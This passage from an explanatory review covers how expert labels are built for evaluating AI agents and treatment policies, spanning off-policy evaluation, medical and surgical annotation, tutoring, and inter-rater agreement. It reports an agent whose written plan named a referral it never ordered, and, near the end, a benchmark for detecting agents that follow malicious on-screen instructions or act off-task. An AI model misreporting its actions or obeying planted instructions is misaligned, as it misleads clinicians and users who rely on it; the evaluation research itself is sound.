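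The proof also assumes that researchers know how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Hospital records contain the choice but not its probability, so researchers have to estimate it. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that all three versions give biased results if the estimates are wrong.

Their experiments also test conditions that the proof does not cover. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of phone messages that encourage walking, the researchers deliberately added errors to the estimates. DM⁺-IS did about as well as the best alternative, or better, even when the reward model was also faulty. The published sepsis results are averages over six behaviour policies. Three of these never chose some of the treatments that the new policy chose, and those treatments made up 10% to 30% of the new policy's choices. The averages therefore do not show how well the method worked without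 common support.

The third experiment used real patient records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. Mandyam and colleagues used the potassium treatment of patients without kidney disease as the old policy and that of patients with kidney disease as the new one. Patients with kidney disease usually receive lower doses because their kidneys clear potassium less well. OpenAI's model o1 predicted each patient's potassium level after doses the patient had not received, and a treatment counted as successful if the level was in the normal range. With 100 predictions, DM⁺-IS had the lowest error of all the methods tested. Its error fell at first as the number of predictions grew and then levelled off, while the other two versions' error stayed high.

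This is encouraging, but the researchers had to estimate the treatment probabilities of both policies. They also used the average result among patients with kidney disease as the new policy's "true" value, and these patients may respond differently to the same dose. Some of the measured error may therefore reflect differences between the patients rather than the policies.

### When extra estimates do harm

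Even where the guarantee holds, estimates are right only on average, so a single estimate can still be inaccurate. Bad expert estimates make the reward model worse, which makes the final answer vary more from one dataset to the next. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an additional estimate is worth having in DM⁺-IS.

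Take one treatment for one kind of patient, with $m$ real results and $n$ expert estimates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the experts' average error, and $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ the variances of the real results and of the estimates. If the reward model simply averages all of them, the variance of the final answer includes a part proportional to

$$\frac{n^2\varepsilon^2 + (1-\pi_b)\left(m\sigma^2 + n\sigma_g^2\right)}{(m+n)^2}.$$

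This expression leaves out interactions with errors for other treatments. Suppose the hospital has 10 real results for the high dose, which doctors choose in 20% of cases. Experts overestimate its success rate by 0.2, and both variances are 0.21. The expression equals 0.0168 with no expert estimates, 0.0151 with three and 0.0184 with ten. Compared with having none, three estimates reduce this part of the variance by about 10%, while ten increase it by about 10%.

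If another kind of expert gives estimates that are nearly right on average and fairly consistent, each estimate helps. If the estimates are nearly right on average but vary widely, a few do harm and only a large batch helps. If they are biased and also vary widely, the hospital should not collect any.

Xiang and colleagues also developed a procedure for choosing which estimates to buy, and from whom, on a limited budget. Compared with using no estimates, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% in a simulated clinic. In a test based on records from an online tutoring system, where three language models predicted how long students would take to answer, it reduced the error by 10.8%. A much simpler rule, repeatedly buying the estimate with the greatest benefit for its cost, reduced it by 10.6% in the same test, so a hospital may not need the full procedure.

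The harder part is finding out how biased the experts are. When Xiang and colleagues did not assume they knew the bias in advance, they compared pilot estimates with 20 real results for every kind of patient and treatment. A hospital cannot do this for a treatment it has never given.

### Replacing clinicians with language models

Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, used language models in place of clinicians for the whole task, one of several labelling jobs that models can take over. They studied patients in MIMIC-IV who were not in intensive care, of whom 1,622 had received potassium and 1,187 had received concentrated salt solution to raise their sodium. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supplied the estimates in three steps:

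1. The model receives a summary of the patient's previous four hours, including laboratory results and medicines, and a note from the medical reference UpToDate about which features matter most.
2. It predicts the patient's potassium or sodium level three hours after the end of a dose that the patient did not receive.
3. A fixed formula turns the predicted level into a reward. A level in the normal range earns 1, and the reward falls as the level moves away from that range.

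Separating the prediction from the reward is a good idea for human experts too. A clinician can predict a laboratory value more naturally than a "reward", and others can check the prediction if the patient did receive that dose. When the researchers checked the models' predictions this way, the models put the level in the right broad category fairly reliably. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, were 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. But this check measures accuracy only for doses that doctors had chosen for those patients.

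The fixed formula also needs attention. For a level $x$ above the upper limit $b$ of the normal range, the reward is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-b}{2.5}\right)^2\right).$$

With the paper's upper limit of 4.5 for potassium, a level of 7.0 still receives a reward of 0.61, even though it is a medical emergency. Even a very accurate estimate of this reward can therefore be of little use in judging which policy is safer.

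*APRIL* uses only the reward model, without the correction from real results, because the treatment probabilities were unknown. This avoids errors from badly estimated ratios but removes the protection that made DM⁺-IS the safest version in *CANDOR*. If a language model is consistently wrong about high doses, nothing corrects that error in the final estimate.

The researchers split the patients into two groups in three different ways, each time using one group's records to estimate results in the other. The estimates helped most when the two groups had received very different treatment. When low-dose patients represented the old policy and high-dose patients the new one, the best models' estimates reduced the error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the researchers used women's records to estimate results for men, whose treatment was nearly the same, the error was already close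 to zero and some models' estimates did not significantly reduce it. No single model was best at both tasks.

As in the earlier MIMIC-IV experiment, the true value came from different patients. Doctors probably gave high doses to patients with lower potassium, so the comparison again mixes the effect of the policy with differences between patients.

Extra estimates stopped helping at about 700 for potassium and 500 for sodium. Using two models did not get past this limit. For potassium, averaging the predictions of o1 and o3-mini gave worse results than using o1 alone. The researchers suggest deciding when to stop by measuring how evenly the data cover the possible doses. If $\hat p(a)$ is the share of real results and estimates that concern dose $a$, the entropy

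$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\ln \hat p(a)$$

is highest when every dose has the same share. With four potassium doses, the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The gains levelled off as the entropy approached its maximum.

Entropy is easy to calculate, but it measures coverage, not accuracy. It would rise the same way even if every prediction were wrong. A hospital could use it to decide when to stop collecting estimates, but would need another test of whether to trust them.

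### Asking people what did happen

People can also contribute to off-policy evaluation without predicting anything. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a nonprofit that helps homeless people apply for housing. Its outreach workers had written about 40,000 notes on their contacts with clients, but the notes did not state each client's progress in a form researchers could count. Master's students in social work read some of the notes and coded the progress described in them, from none to a new housing placement. The researchers then used statistical methods to estimate what would have happened with more frequent outreach.

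The students' labels were necessary because an ordinary language model underestimated progress. Gemma 3 12B placed about 1.0% of notes in the highest category, which covers milestones such as a completed appointment or a new home, while the students placed 4.6% there. The difference disappeared after the researchers trained the model further on the students' labels.

Chae and colleagues also calculated which notes people should read. A human label is most useful when both the model's coding is uncertain and the client's case counts heavily in the evaluation of the new policy. Choosing notes this way gave equally precise results with 25% to 31% fewer human labels than choosing at random, for budgets that covered about a third to a half of the cases. Choosing by uncertainty alone gave little of this benefit.

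Their policy moved each client up one level on a five-level scale of outreach. They estimated that this would raise the share of clients whose housing improved from 22.5% to 27.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.0% to 32.8%. Such a modest change is easier to evaluate than a new drug because the nonprofit already provides these levels of outreach to some clients. The estimate also assumes that outreach depended only on recorded information. This kind of assumption is plausible when visits follow a regular schedule, but less plausible when a doctor raises a dose because a patient looks unwell.

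### Who supplied the labels

None of these studies asked real clinicians to estimate the results of treatments that patients had not received.

| Study | Cases | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Wiens | Simulated, including sepsis | Simulated estimates |
| *CANDOR* | Simulated, and real potassium patients | Simulated estimates, and o1 for the real patients |
| *APRIL* | Real potassium and sodium patients | Five language models |
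| Xiang and colleagues | Simulated clinic, and a simulation based on real student records | Simulated estimates, and three language models for the students |
| Chae and colleagues | Real clients of a homelessness charity | Social work students, who coded recorded progress |

Neither Tang and Wiens nor *CANDOR* tested their methods with human experts, although both methods were proposed with experts in mind and *APRIL* describes them as relying on experts. Tang and Wiens acknowledge the lack of testing and call for studies of how accuracy depends on the step a clinician is judging and on how common the treatment is.

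A hospital could begin with the check that *APRIL* applied to language models. Clinicians would read past cases with the results hidden, predict what happened under the treatment the patient received, and compare their predictions with the recorded results. This would show whether their predictions are biased and by how much, at least for treatments already in use. To check predictions about a treatment it has never used, the hospital would need results from other hospitals or a clinical trial.

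## Annotation protocols in medicine, surgery and teaching

Clinicians judge colleagues' plans every day, though they may struggle to predict how a patient would have done on another treatment. They know that several plans can be sound, so a label for professional work has to allow all the sound plans and rule out the bad ones. Annotators in medicine mostly do this by listing what any good plan must achieve. Surgeons can mark where it is safe to cut, and teachers can record the decisions behind a reply.

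### From a specialist's answer to a task

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks for AI agents, built from real electronic consultations at Stanford. In these consultations, a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies in writing, recommending tests, treatment or a referral. The benchmark uses that reply as the standard, so no one has to write a correct answer afterwards.

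The researchers started with 185 cases and selected those that required at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. With help from an AI model, they turned each case into four things:

- an **instruction** that gives the agent's role, the date, the patient and the work to deliver
- a **patient record** in a working copy of a hospital records system, which the agent can search and change
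- a **reference solution** that summarises the correct reasoning, with a checklist for reviewers
- a set of **checkpoints**, with programs to grade them.

One task concerns a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol. She takes a replacement drug but reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. Acting as her endocrinologist, the agent must establish the cause of the condition, judge whether her dose is adequate and write a plan. The cause matters because the *primary* form, a disease of the glands themselves, often requires a second drug, fludrocortisone. She has the *secondary* form, in which that drug is not indicated and could raise her blood pressure.

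A note in the patient's record lists her condition as the secondary form. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the note, but decided from a blood test that she had the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone. The agent also mentioned a cardiology referral in its plan but never ordered it. A grader that checked only whether the plan was complete and well organised might have passed it.

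### Eleven reviewers and an AI editor

The patient records also needed checking. To protect privacy, the researchers had shifted dates and laboratory values, removed some diagnoses, added irrelevant ones, and used a language model to rewrite the clinical notes. Any of these changes could have made the specialist's original answer wrong for the altered record.

Eleven physicians with 5 to 12 years' experience reviewed the tasks in three stages:

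1. A physician checks whether the instruction is clear, the reasoning is sound, anything important is missing, any action could harm the patient, and the facts match the record. Every objection needs a written explanation.
2. An AI agent turns the comments into specific edits. For each edit, it records the comment that prompted it, the old and new text, and a reason. If a change to the solution also requires a change to a checkpoint, the agent proposes both together.
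3. Physicians approve or reject each edit. Rejected edits go back to the second stage until the physicians have approved every change.

A review session took about 20 minutes, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average. This division of work is sensible because the AI agent keeps four documents consistent, which is tedious for a person, while physicians decide what the documents should require. But reviewers who see only proposed edits may not notice a problem that the first review missed.

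The reviewers' backgrounds also limited the errors they could catch. Nine of the 11 work in internal medicine, while the tasks cover 21 specialties, including dermatology and gynaecology. Liu and colleagues describe the 11 as second-tier reviewers, who check that a task still reflects the specialist's answer. They were better placed to notice an altered dose than a mistake by the specialist.

### How the checkpoints work as labels

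The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints between them. Of these, 356 test clinical reasoning, 112 test actions such as ordering a scan, 103 test whether the agent found the necessary data, and 99 test its written notes. The researchers used three kinds of graders:

| Grader | What it suits | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Prescriptions, tests and referrals | A program searches the record for an order that the agent created, with the right drug, dose range and frequency |
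| Hybrid | Calculated results, such as a stroke-risk score | A program calculates the score from the record, an AI model finds the agent's figure in its note, and the program compares the two |
| Model | Reasoning and documentation | An AI model applies a detailed rubric and answers pass, partial or fail |

The code grader would catch a missing referral even if the agent wrote about it convincingly. The researchers found that agents often made this kind of mistake, putting the right action in their notes but never placing the order.

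Checkpoints test only milestones, so an agent may read the notes and laboratory results in either order and prescribe any dose in the accepted range. But each set of checkpoints comes from one specialist's answer. If another specialist would have chosen a different drug for good reasons, an agent that chose it would fail unless somebody had widened the criterion. The review criteria do not include a search for sound plans that the checkpoints would reject. To look for such plans, reviewers could have a second specialist write one without seeing the first, then run both through the graders.

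A task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of its checkpoints. If $c_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the result of a task with $K$ checkpoints is

$$\text{success} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k.$$

In May 2026, the best agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks on average over three runs. By November, the best result had risen to 62%, by Claude Fable 5.1. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), which compares models on several medical tests, reported this result, along with 61% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each model attempted each task only once, so the order of these three could easily change.

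Claude Fable 5.1 failed only about 9% of individual checkpoints but 38% of tasks, because failing one checkpoint fails the whole task. The task failure rate is more relevant to a doctor deciding whether to leave a case to an agent, while a developer deciding what to fix can learn more from the individual checkpoints. Across the ten models whose results *InclusionMed* breaks down by type of checkpoint, the median failure rate was 4.9% for finding data, 12.8% for reasoning, 14.6% for documentation and 17.4% for actions. A developer with limited time from physicians might therefore ask them to correct the agent's orders first.

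### Giving credit only above a threshold

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard for written medical answers. The test contains 2,500 Chinese cases, which 141 physicians wrote or adapted from real ones. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria and was reviewed by a second physician. The number of criteria came from a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. Shorter lists left out essential content, and much longer ones gave too much weight to minor details.

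An average over the criteria would reward an answer for a few scattered points, such as a polite tone and advice to see a doctor. Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. If an answer meets $s$ of $N$ criteria and the threshold is $k$, its credit is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; s-k+1)}{N-k+1}.$$

With $N = 30$ criteria and a threshold of $k = 10$, an answer that meets 9 criteria earns no credit, one that meets 10 earns 1/21 (about 5%), and one that meets 20 earns 11/21 (about 52%). GPT-5.2 did best among 11 models available in early 2026, meeting 52.1% of the criteria but earning only 32.9% of the available credit.

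The threshold came from physicians' own replies to 285 of the cases, which a separate group graded. The replies met an average of 10.19 criteria, which the researchers rounded to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' replies would have earned no credit. Those replies weren't necessarily bad, because the criteria reward points that an answer states explicitly, and a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious. Falling below 10 is therefore weak evidence that an answer is clinically unacceptable.

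Physicians graded the replies that set the threshold, but GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers, and it was stricter. On a shared set of model answers, GPT-5.1 counted 36.9% of the criteria as met, or about 11 per answer, while two groups of physicians counted 51.0% and 54.3%, or about 15 or 16. Physicians would probably have given the models higher scores.

Scoring an answer by the number of criteria it meets allows for many kinds of good answer, since there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 criteria from 30. But an answer could also pass without mentioning the one sign that should send a patient to hospital. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that weighting criteria equally does not account for the severity of errors, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

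*PhysicianBench* has the opposite weakness, because a minor omission can fail an otherwise excellent plan. The two rules can be combined. Physicians could mark a few criteria as essential, require all of those, and apply a threshold to the rest:

$$\text{acceptable} = \left(\prod_{j \in \text{essential}} c_j\right) \times \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j \in \text{other}} c_j \geq k\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the answer meets at least $k$ of the other criteria and 0 otherwise. For the woman with the adrenal condition, the essential criteria would include identifying the secondary form and not prescribing fludrocortisone.

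### Marking where a surgeon may cut

A surgeon can't easily reduce an operation to items in a medical record. Removing a gallbladder through small incisions involves thousands of movements, and two good surgeons will move differently. Copying the recorded movements would also reproduce the surgeon's mistakes.

The most serious mistake in gallbladder removal is to cut the main bile duct, mistaking it for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software meant to prevent this. It cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which found that the main cause in 97% of cases was a visual illusion rather than poor technique.

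Surgeons guard against this danger with a checkpoint called the *critical view of safety*. Before cutting, the surgeon should clear the tissue from the *hepatocystic triangle*, which lies between the two ducts and the liver, and separate the lower third of the gallbladder from its bed. Exactly two structures should then be visible entering the gallbladder. The rule does not specify how to obtain this view. The complete view was present in only 4.33% of one set of 431 videos covered by the review, so an agent trained to copy such operations would have few examples that meet the standard. The checkpoint needs an exception for cases where severe inflammation makes the view unsafe or impossible to obtain.

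For *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (2020), Madani, Namazi and colleagues had surgeons label regions instead of movements. Their model, GoNoGoNet, colours a video image to show a Go zone, where dissection is safe, and a No-Go zone, where it is dangerous. According to the review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, the Go zone lies inside the triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder. The No-Go zone includes the deeper part of the triangle and the area where the main ducts and vessels enter the liver. Any movement inside the Go zone is acceptable, regardless of what the filmed surgeon did next.

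Madani and colleagues used 2,627 training frames from 290 operations by 153 surgeons in 37 countries. The annotators first agreed on definitions and practised for an hour. Three surgeons then drew the zones, and a fourth reviewed all the annotations.

To compare the model's zone $A$ with the surgeons' zone $B$, the researchers used the F1 score, which for images is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

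The overlap score is 1 if the two zones match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. If the zones are the same size, it is the share of each that overlaps the other. On images held back from training, the model averaged 0.70 for Go zones and 0.83 for No-Go zones.

Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*, then compared the model with a different panel. Six experienced surgeons drew zones freehand on 47 frames from 25 new videos, and the researchers combined the drawings into a consensus based on pixel-by-pixel agreement. The model's F1 score was 0.80 for No-Go zones, almost as high as before, but only 0.58 for Go zones. It found 52% of the area the panel considered safe, and on average about 30% of what it marked as safe was outside the panel's Go zone.

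Its *accuracy* for Go zones was nevertheless 0.92. Accuracy counts every pixel, and most of the image is background that nobody would mark. If a Go zone covers a tenth of the image, a program that marks nothing is 90% accurate. Developers who use drawn zones as labels should therefore report overlap, with separate figures for safe and dangerous zones.

### What the space between the zones means

Software that learns from these labels must also handle tissue that is in neither zone. Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, ran GoNoGoNet on 11 videos of operations in which a bile duct was injured and 11 of operations that experts considered safe. The share of instrument-tissue contacts outside the Go zone was 33.6 percentage points higher in the injury group, which suggests that the zones are related to surgical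 safety.

Of the 11 contacts that caused injuries, four were in the No-Go zone, two were in the Go zone, and five were outside both. An alarm that sounded only in the No-Go zone would have missed seven of them. A rule that treated all unmarked tissue as forbidden would have caught nine, but it would have interrupted a lot of harmless work, since surgeons in the safe group also worked outside the Go zone at times. Annotators should therefore say whether an unmarked area is acceptable, dangerous or impossible to judge from the image, because an agent needs to distinguish these cases and can't do so if the area is left blank.

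The pilot study *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* based its alert zone on a written guideline for treating gallbladder inflammation. Five trainee surgeons answered ten questions about where to start cutting. They were right 58% of the time with ordinary videos and 90% with the zone displayed. Experts had defined the correct answers by consensus, so the trainees learned where experts would start, which isn't quite the same as operating more safely.

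No study in the review by Cosma and colleagues, which covers research up to mid-August 2026, showed that such software reduces bile duct injuries. Many of the studies excluded or under-represented difficult operations, where help would matter most. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a copy of a trial listing, describes a randomised trial of live GoNoGoNet guidance with 70 participants, due to finish in July 2026. The trial could show whether surgeons behave differently, but it is too small to show whether fewer patients are injured, because major bile duct injuries occur in only roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of operations.

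### Adding the surgeon's reasons

A coloured zone marks an area as safe but doesn't show why, or what to do there. *SurGo-R1* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this information to 2,686 frames from 21 gallbladder operations. For each frame, a surgeon recorded the stage of the operation, drew a box around the safe area (the Go zone), described how well the anatomy was exposed, and then wrote the next action and the main risk.

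During preparation, the "Go zone" is the area the surgeon needs to clear, and later it is the best place to operate. A model that misidentifies the stage of the operation may therefore draw a box in the right place for the wrong reason. By the researchers' strictest measure, a box counts only if the model also named the stage correctly. Their own model met that standard on 54.8% of frames from four operations it had not seen.

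Six surgeons agreed on the definitions at a meeting. Three of them, each with more than three years' experience, divided the videos among themselves. Three chief surgeons with more than 15 years' experience then reviewed every frame, and a frame could enter the dataset only if all three agreed. They sent back 90 frames from four videos, mostly because a box went slightly beyond the anatomical boundary or the written reasoning was fragmented.

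Unanimity after review is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because each frame had one original annotator and the chief surgeons judged a finished label, which is easier to accept than to produce. Each label also contains only one next action, so it can't record alternatives, such as a second surgeon's preference to improve the exposure before continuing. The annotators used the surrounding video to choose the action, so they may sometimes have described what the filmed surgeon did next. Hiding the rest of the video until they had written their answer, as NORA did with everyday scenes, would reduce this risk.

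### Drawing out what experts leave unsaid

Even a surgeon who is asked for reasons may leave out the most important ones, because with practice people stop noticing many of their own decisions. An experienced surgeon may slow down when the tissue looks a certain way without being able to say what changed.

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview and observation methods for finding these decisions. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, tested it with trauma surgeons who described how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The researchers reported that a description produced through cognitive task analysis was roughly 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided ones, but this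 large improvement is based on an interview with only one surgeon.

One well-known version is the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) developed partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer goes over one real incident several times:

1. The expert chooses a difficult case and tells it from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer and expert put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently.
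3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve and which other actions they considered.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if the duct had been wider? What would a trainee have missed?

The third and fourth passes produce counterfactual labels and show which facts would change the decision. A checkpoint or an exception needs to contain those facts. For example, a surgeon might explain that the usual plan is no longer safe once inflammation hides the triangle, and name the signs that would make them stop.

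Experts interviewed about a past case know how it ended, which can bias their accounts, and a persistent interviewer may get a plausible reason that played no part in the original decision. Interviewers can reduce these problems by starting with the facts available at the time and asking several experts about the same case. Interviews also take too long to repeat for thousands of examples, so a practical approach is to interview a few experts, turn their decisions into a short form, and have other experts fill it in for each new case.

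### Labelling a teacher's decisions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this approach to help inexperienced tutors respond to mistakes in mathematics. Their paper, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, introduces a method called Bridge. Experienced teachers read an excerpt from a real online tutoring session that ends with a student's mistake. They make three decisions before writing a better reply than the novice tutor's:

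- What kind of **error** did the student make? For instance, the student may have guessed, been careless or misunderstood the question.
- Which **strategy** fits? The teacher might ask a question, give a hint or simplify the problem.
- What is the **intention** behind it, such as finding out how the student is thinking or correcting the mistake?

Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/4 and gets 2/6. The novice tutor replies, "Not quite, the answer is 3/4." A teacher might label the error as a misunderstanding of what the bottom number means, choose to simplify the problem, and intend the student to discover the contradiction. The new reply could be: "Is 2/6 more or less than the 1/2 you started with?" Another teacher might ask the student to draw the fractions. The replies share few words, but the labels show that they serve the same purpose. (This example is invented.)

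The dataset contains 700 excerpts with such labels. To test whether the decisions were useful, the researchers had GPT-4 write replies with and without them, and people rated the results. Replies based on the teachers' decisions scored 76% higher than replies written without them. Replies based on randomly chosen decisions scored 97% lower than those based on the teachers' decisions. Both percentages are relative differences in scores, not in the number of people who preferred each kind of reply.

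The random decisions are the most informative part of the comparison because they show that the strategy had to fit the student's mistake, and that telling GPT-4 to use just any teaching strategy was not enough. But the expert decisions came from humans who had read each particular conversation, so the result shows that GPT-4 can carry out a teacher's decision without showing that it can make one itself.

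Like the tutor, the teachers see only the text of the conversation, not the student's face or previous homework, so a label such as "careless" may be little more than a guess. It is often safer to find out first what the student was thinking.

### From labels to a classroom trial

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a system built on the same model of expert thinking. During a live text session, a tutor could ask the system for suggested replies, choose a different teaching strategy, and edit the text before sending it. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 school students from under-served communities in the United States. The researchers randomly chose which tutors had access and published their analysis plan in advance.

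Students whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The gain was 9 percentage points for students of the lowest-rated tutors, which makes sense because those tutors had the most to learn from an expert's decisions. In an automatic analysis of more than 550,000 messages, tutors with access also asked more guiding questions and gave away the answer less often.

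Random assignment makes it likely that the system caused the improvement. However, the trial compared Tutor CoPilot with no assistant, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the teachers' decision-making and how much an ordinary chatbot would have achieved. Mastery was also a short-term measure, based on a brief test at the end of the lesson. In interviews, some tutors said the suggestions didn't suit the student's school year, so it may help to record the student's level alongside the error and the strategy.

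### Comparing the fields

The table compares the five sets of labels.

| Labels | Who sets the standard | What the label rests on | How it allows alternatives | How others check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysicianBench* | The specialist who answered the original question | The patient's record and clinical guidelines | Leaves the order of steps open and can accept a range of doses | Physicians approve or reject every edit |
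| *ClinConsensus* | The physicians who wrote the case | The written case, guidelines and local practice | Accepts any 10 of 30 criteria | A second physician reviews each case, and senior clinicians audit about 20% |
| GoNoGoNet | Surgeons who agreed on definitions | The anatomy visible in one frame | Accepts any movement within the zone | A fourth surgeon reviews the drawings |
| *SurGo-R1* | Six surgeons at a consensus meeting | The frame and the surrounding video | Accepts any position in the box, but names one next action | Three chief surgeons must agree |
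| Bridge | Experienced teachers | The conversation up to the mistake | Accepts different wording for the same decision | People rate the replies that result |

The fields differ most in how soon an expert can learn that a label was wrong. A tutor can find out within the hour whether the student solved the next problem, and *Tutor CoPilot* used this kind of result. A surgeon who marks a Go zone may never find out whether it was too large, because most operations go well even when the surgeon works outside it. Surgical labels therefore depend more on agreement between experts, which cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

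The form of a label also affects how easily someone can correct it later. If a guideline changes the recommended dose of a drug, a developer can search the checkpoints for that drug and ask a physician to approve the new range. If surgeons change their minds about the safe distance from the main duct, someone has to redraw the zones in thousands of images. Recording the rule behind each zone, such as a minimum distance from a named structure, would at least show which images need to change.

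## How far experts agree, and what to do when they do not

When developers can't wait to find out whether a label was right, they usually ask a second expert to label the same steps and count how often the two agree. This count is easy to misread, since two experts can agree on most steps simply because most steps are fine, and they can disagree without either being wrong.

### Measuring agreement

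*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Suppose two experts each accept or reject 100 steps from an agent's runs, with these results:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A accepts** | 83 | 7 |
| **Expert A rejects** | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86 steps, so raw agreement is 86%. But each expert accepts 90 of the 100 steps. If they had done so at random, they would still have agreed on about $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the experts achieved. With observed agreement $P_o$ and chance agreement $P_e$,

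$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here matters because a developer who wants to know which steps are bad would get very different lists from the two experts. Of the 17 steps that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only three.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more labellers, who need not be the same people for every item. If $n$ people label item $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$, the share of pairs who agree on that item is

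$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

When three people split two to one, for example, one pair out of three agrees and $P_i = 1/3$. The average of $P_i over all items replaces $P_o$. Chance agreement becomes $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $j$. The two kappas are close when the labellers all use each category about equally often. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran the same customer-service test three times with one agent and compared which tasks succeeded. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of runs ranged from 0.36 to 0.42, and Fleiss' kappa for all three runs was 0.38.

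### How often physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. Each case consisted of a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and physicians decided whether the response met the criterion. The data covered 29,511 cases and 34 criteria, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians.

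The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate varied only moderately across seven groups of criteria, from 19.2% for hedging (how a response expresses uncertainty) to 30.0% for context seeking (whether it asks for information it needs). Physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, so the overall disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4, by a rough calculation.

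Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts between three sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician, since some are stricter than others | 2.4% |
| The criterion, since some are harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the individual case | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient graders are not the main problem. Better criteria may not help much either. The criterion has some influence on whether a response passes, but it accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

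Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency in how physicians judge particular cases. That is probably too broad. Their model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes differences in whether responses meet a criterion, which both physicians can often see. The pass rate and the disagreement rate imply that differences the physicians agreed on account for roughly 20 of the 82 percentage points, leaving about 60 for disagreement over particular responses.

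Attempts to predict this disagreement mostly failed. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties found a reliable difference. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a statistical model that used features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion could pick out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians disagreed most about borderline responses, but this is partly because the researchers used the same votes to measure both quality and disagreement.

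The data also cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency, because no physician graded the same case twice. Inconsistency may be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

### Why another test reached 0.84

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, for MisActBench, a test of whether software can spot an agent's misaligned actions. Three people independently labelled 2,264 steps by agents using a computer. They marked each step as aligned with the user's task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action: following a malicious instruction planted on the screen, causing harm by accident, or doing something irrelevant.

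The gap between this figure and the one for physicians is not evidence that computer use is easier to judge than medicine, partly because the annotators faced a more lenient question. An action counts as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences and could plausibly contribute to the task, even if it is inefficient or fails completely. The annotators could therefore agree that a step was aligned without agreeing that it was good, whereas the physicians had to decide whether a response was good enough.

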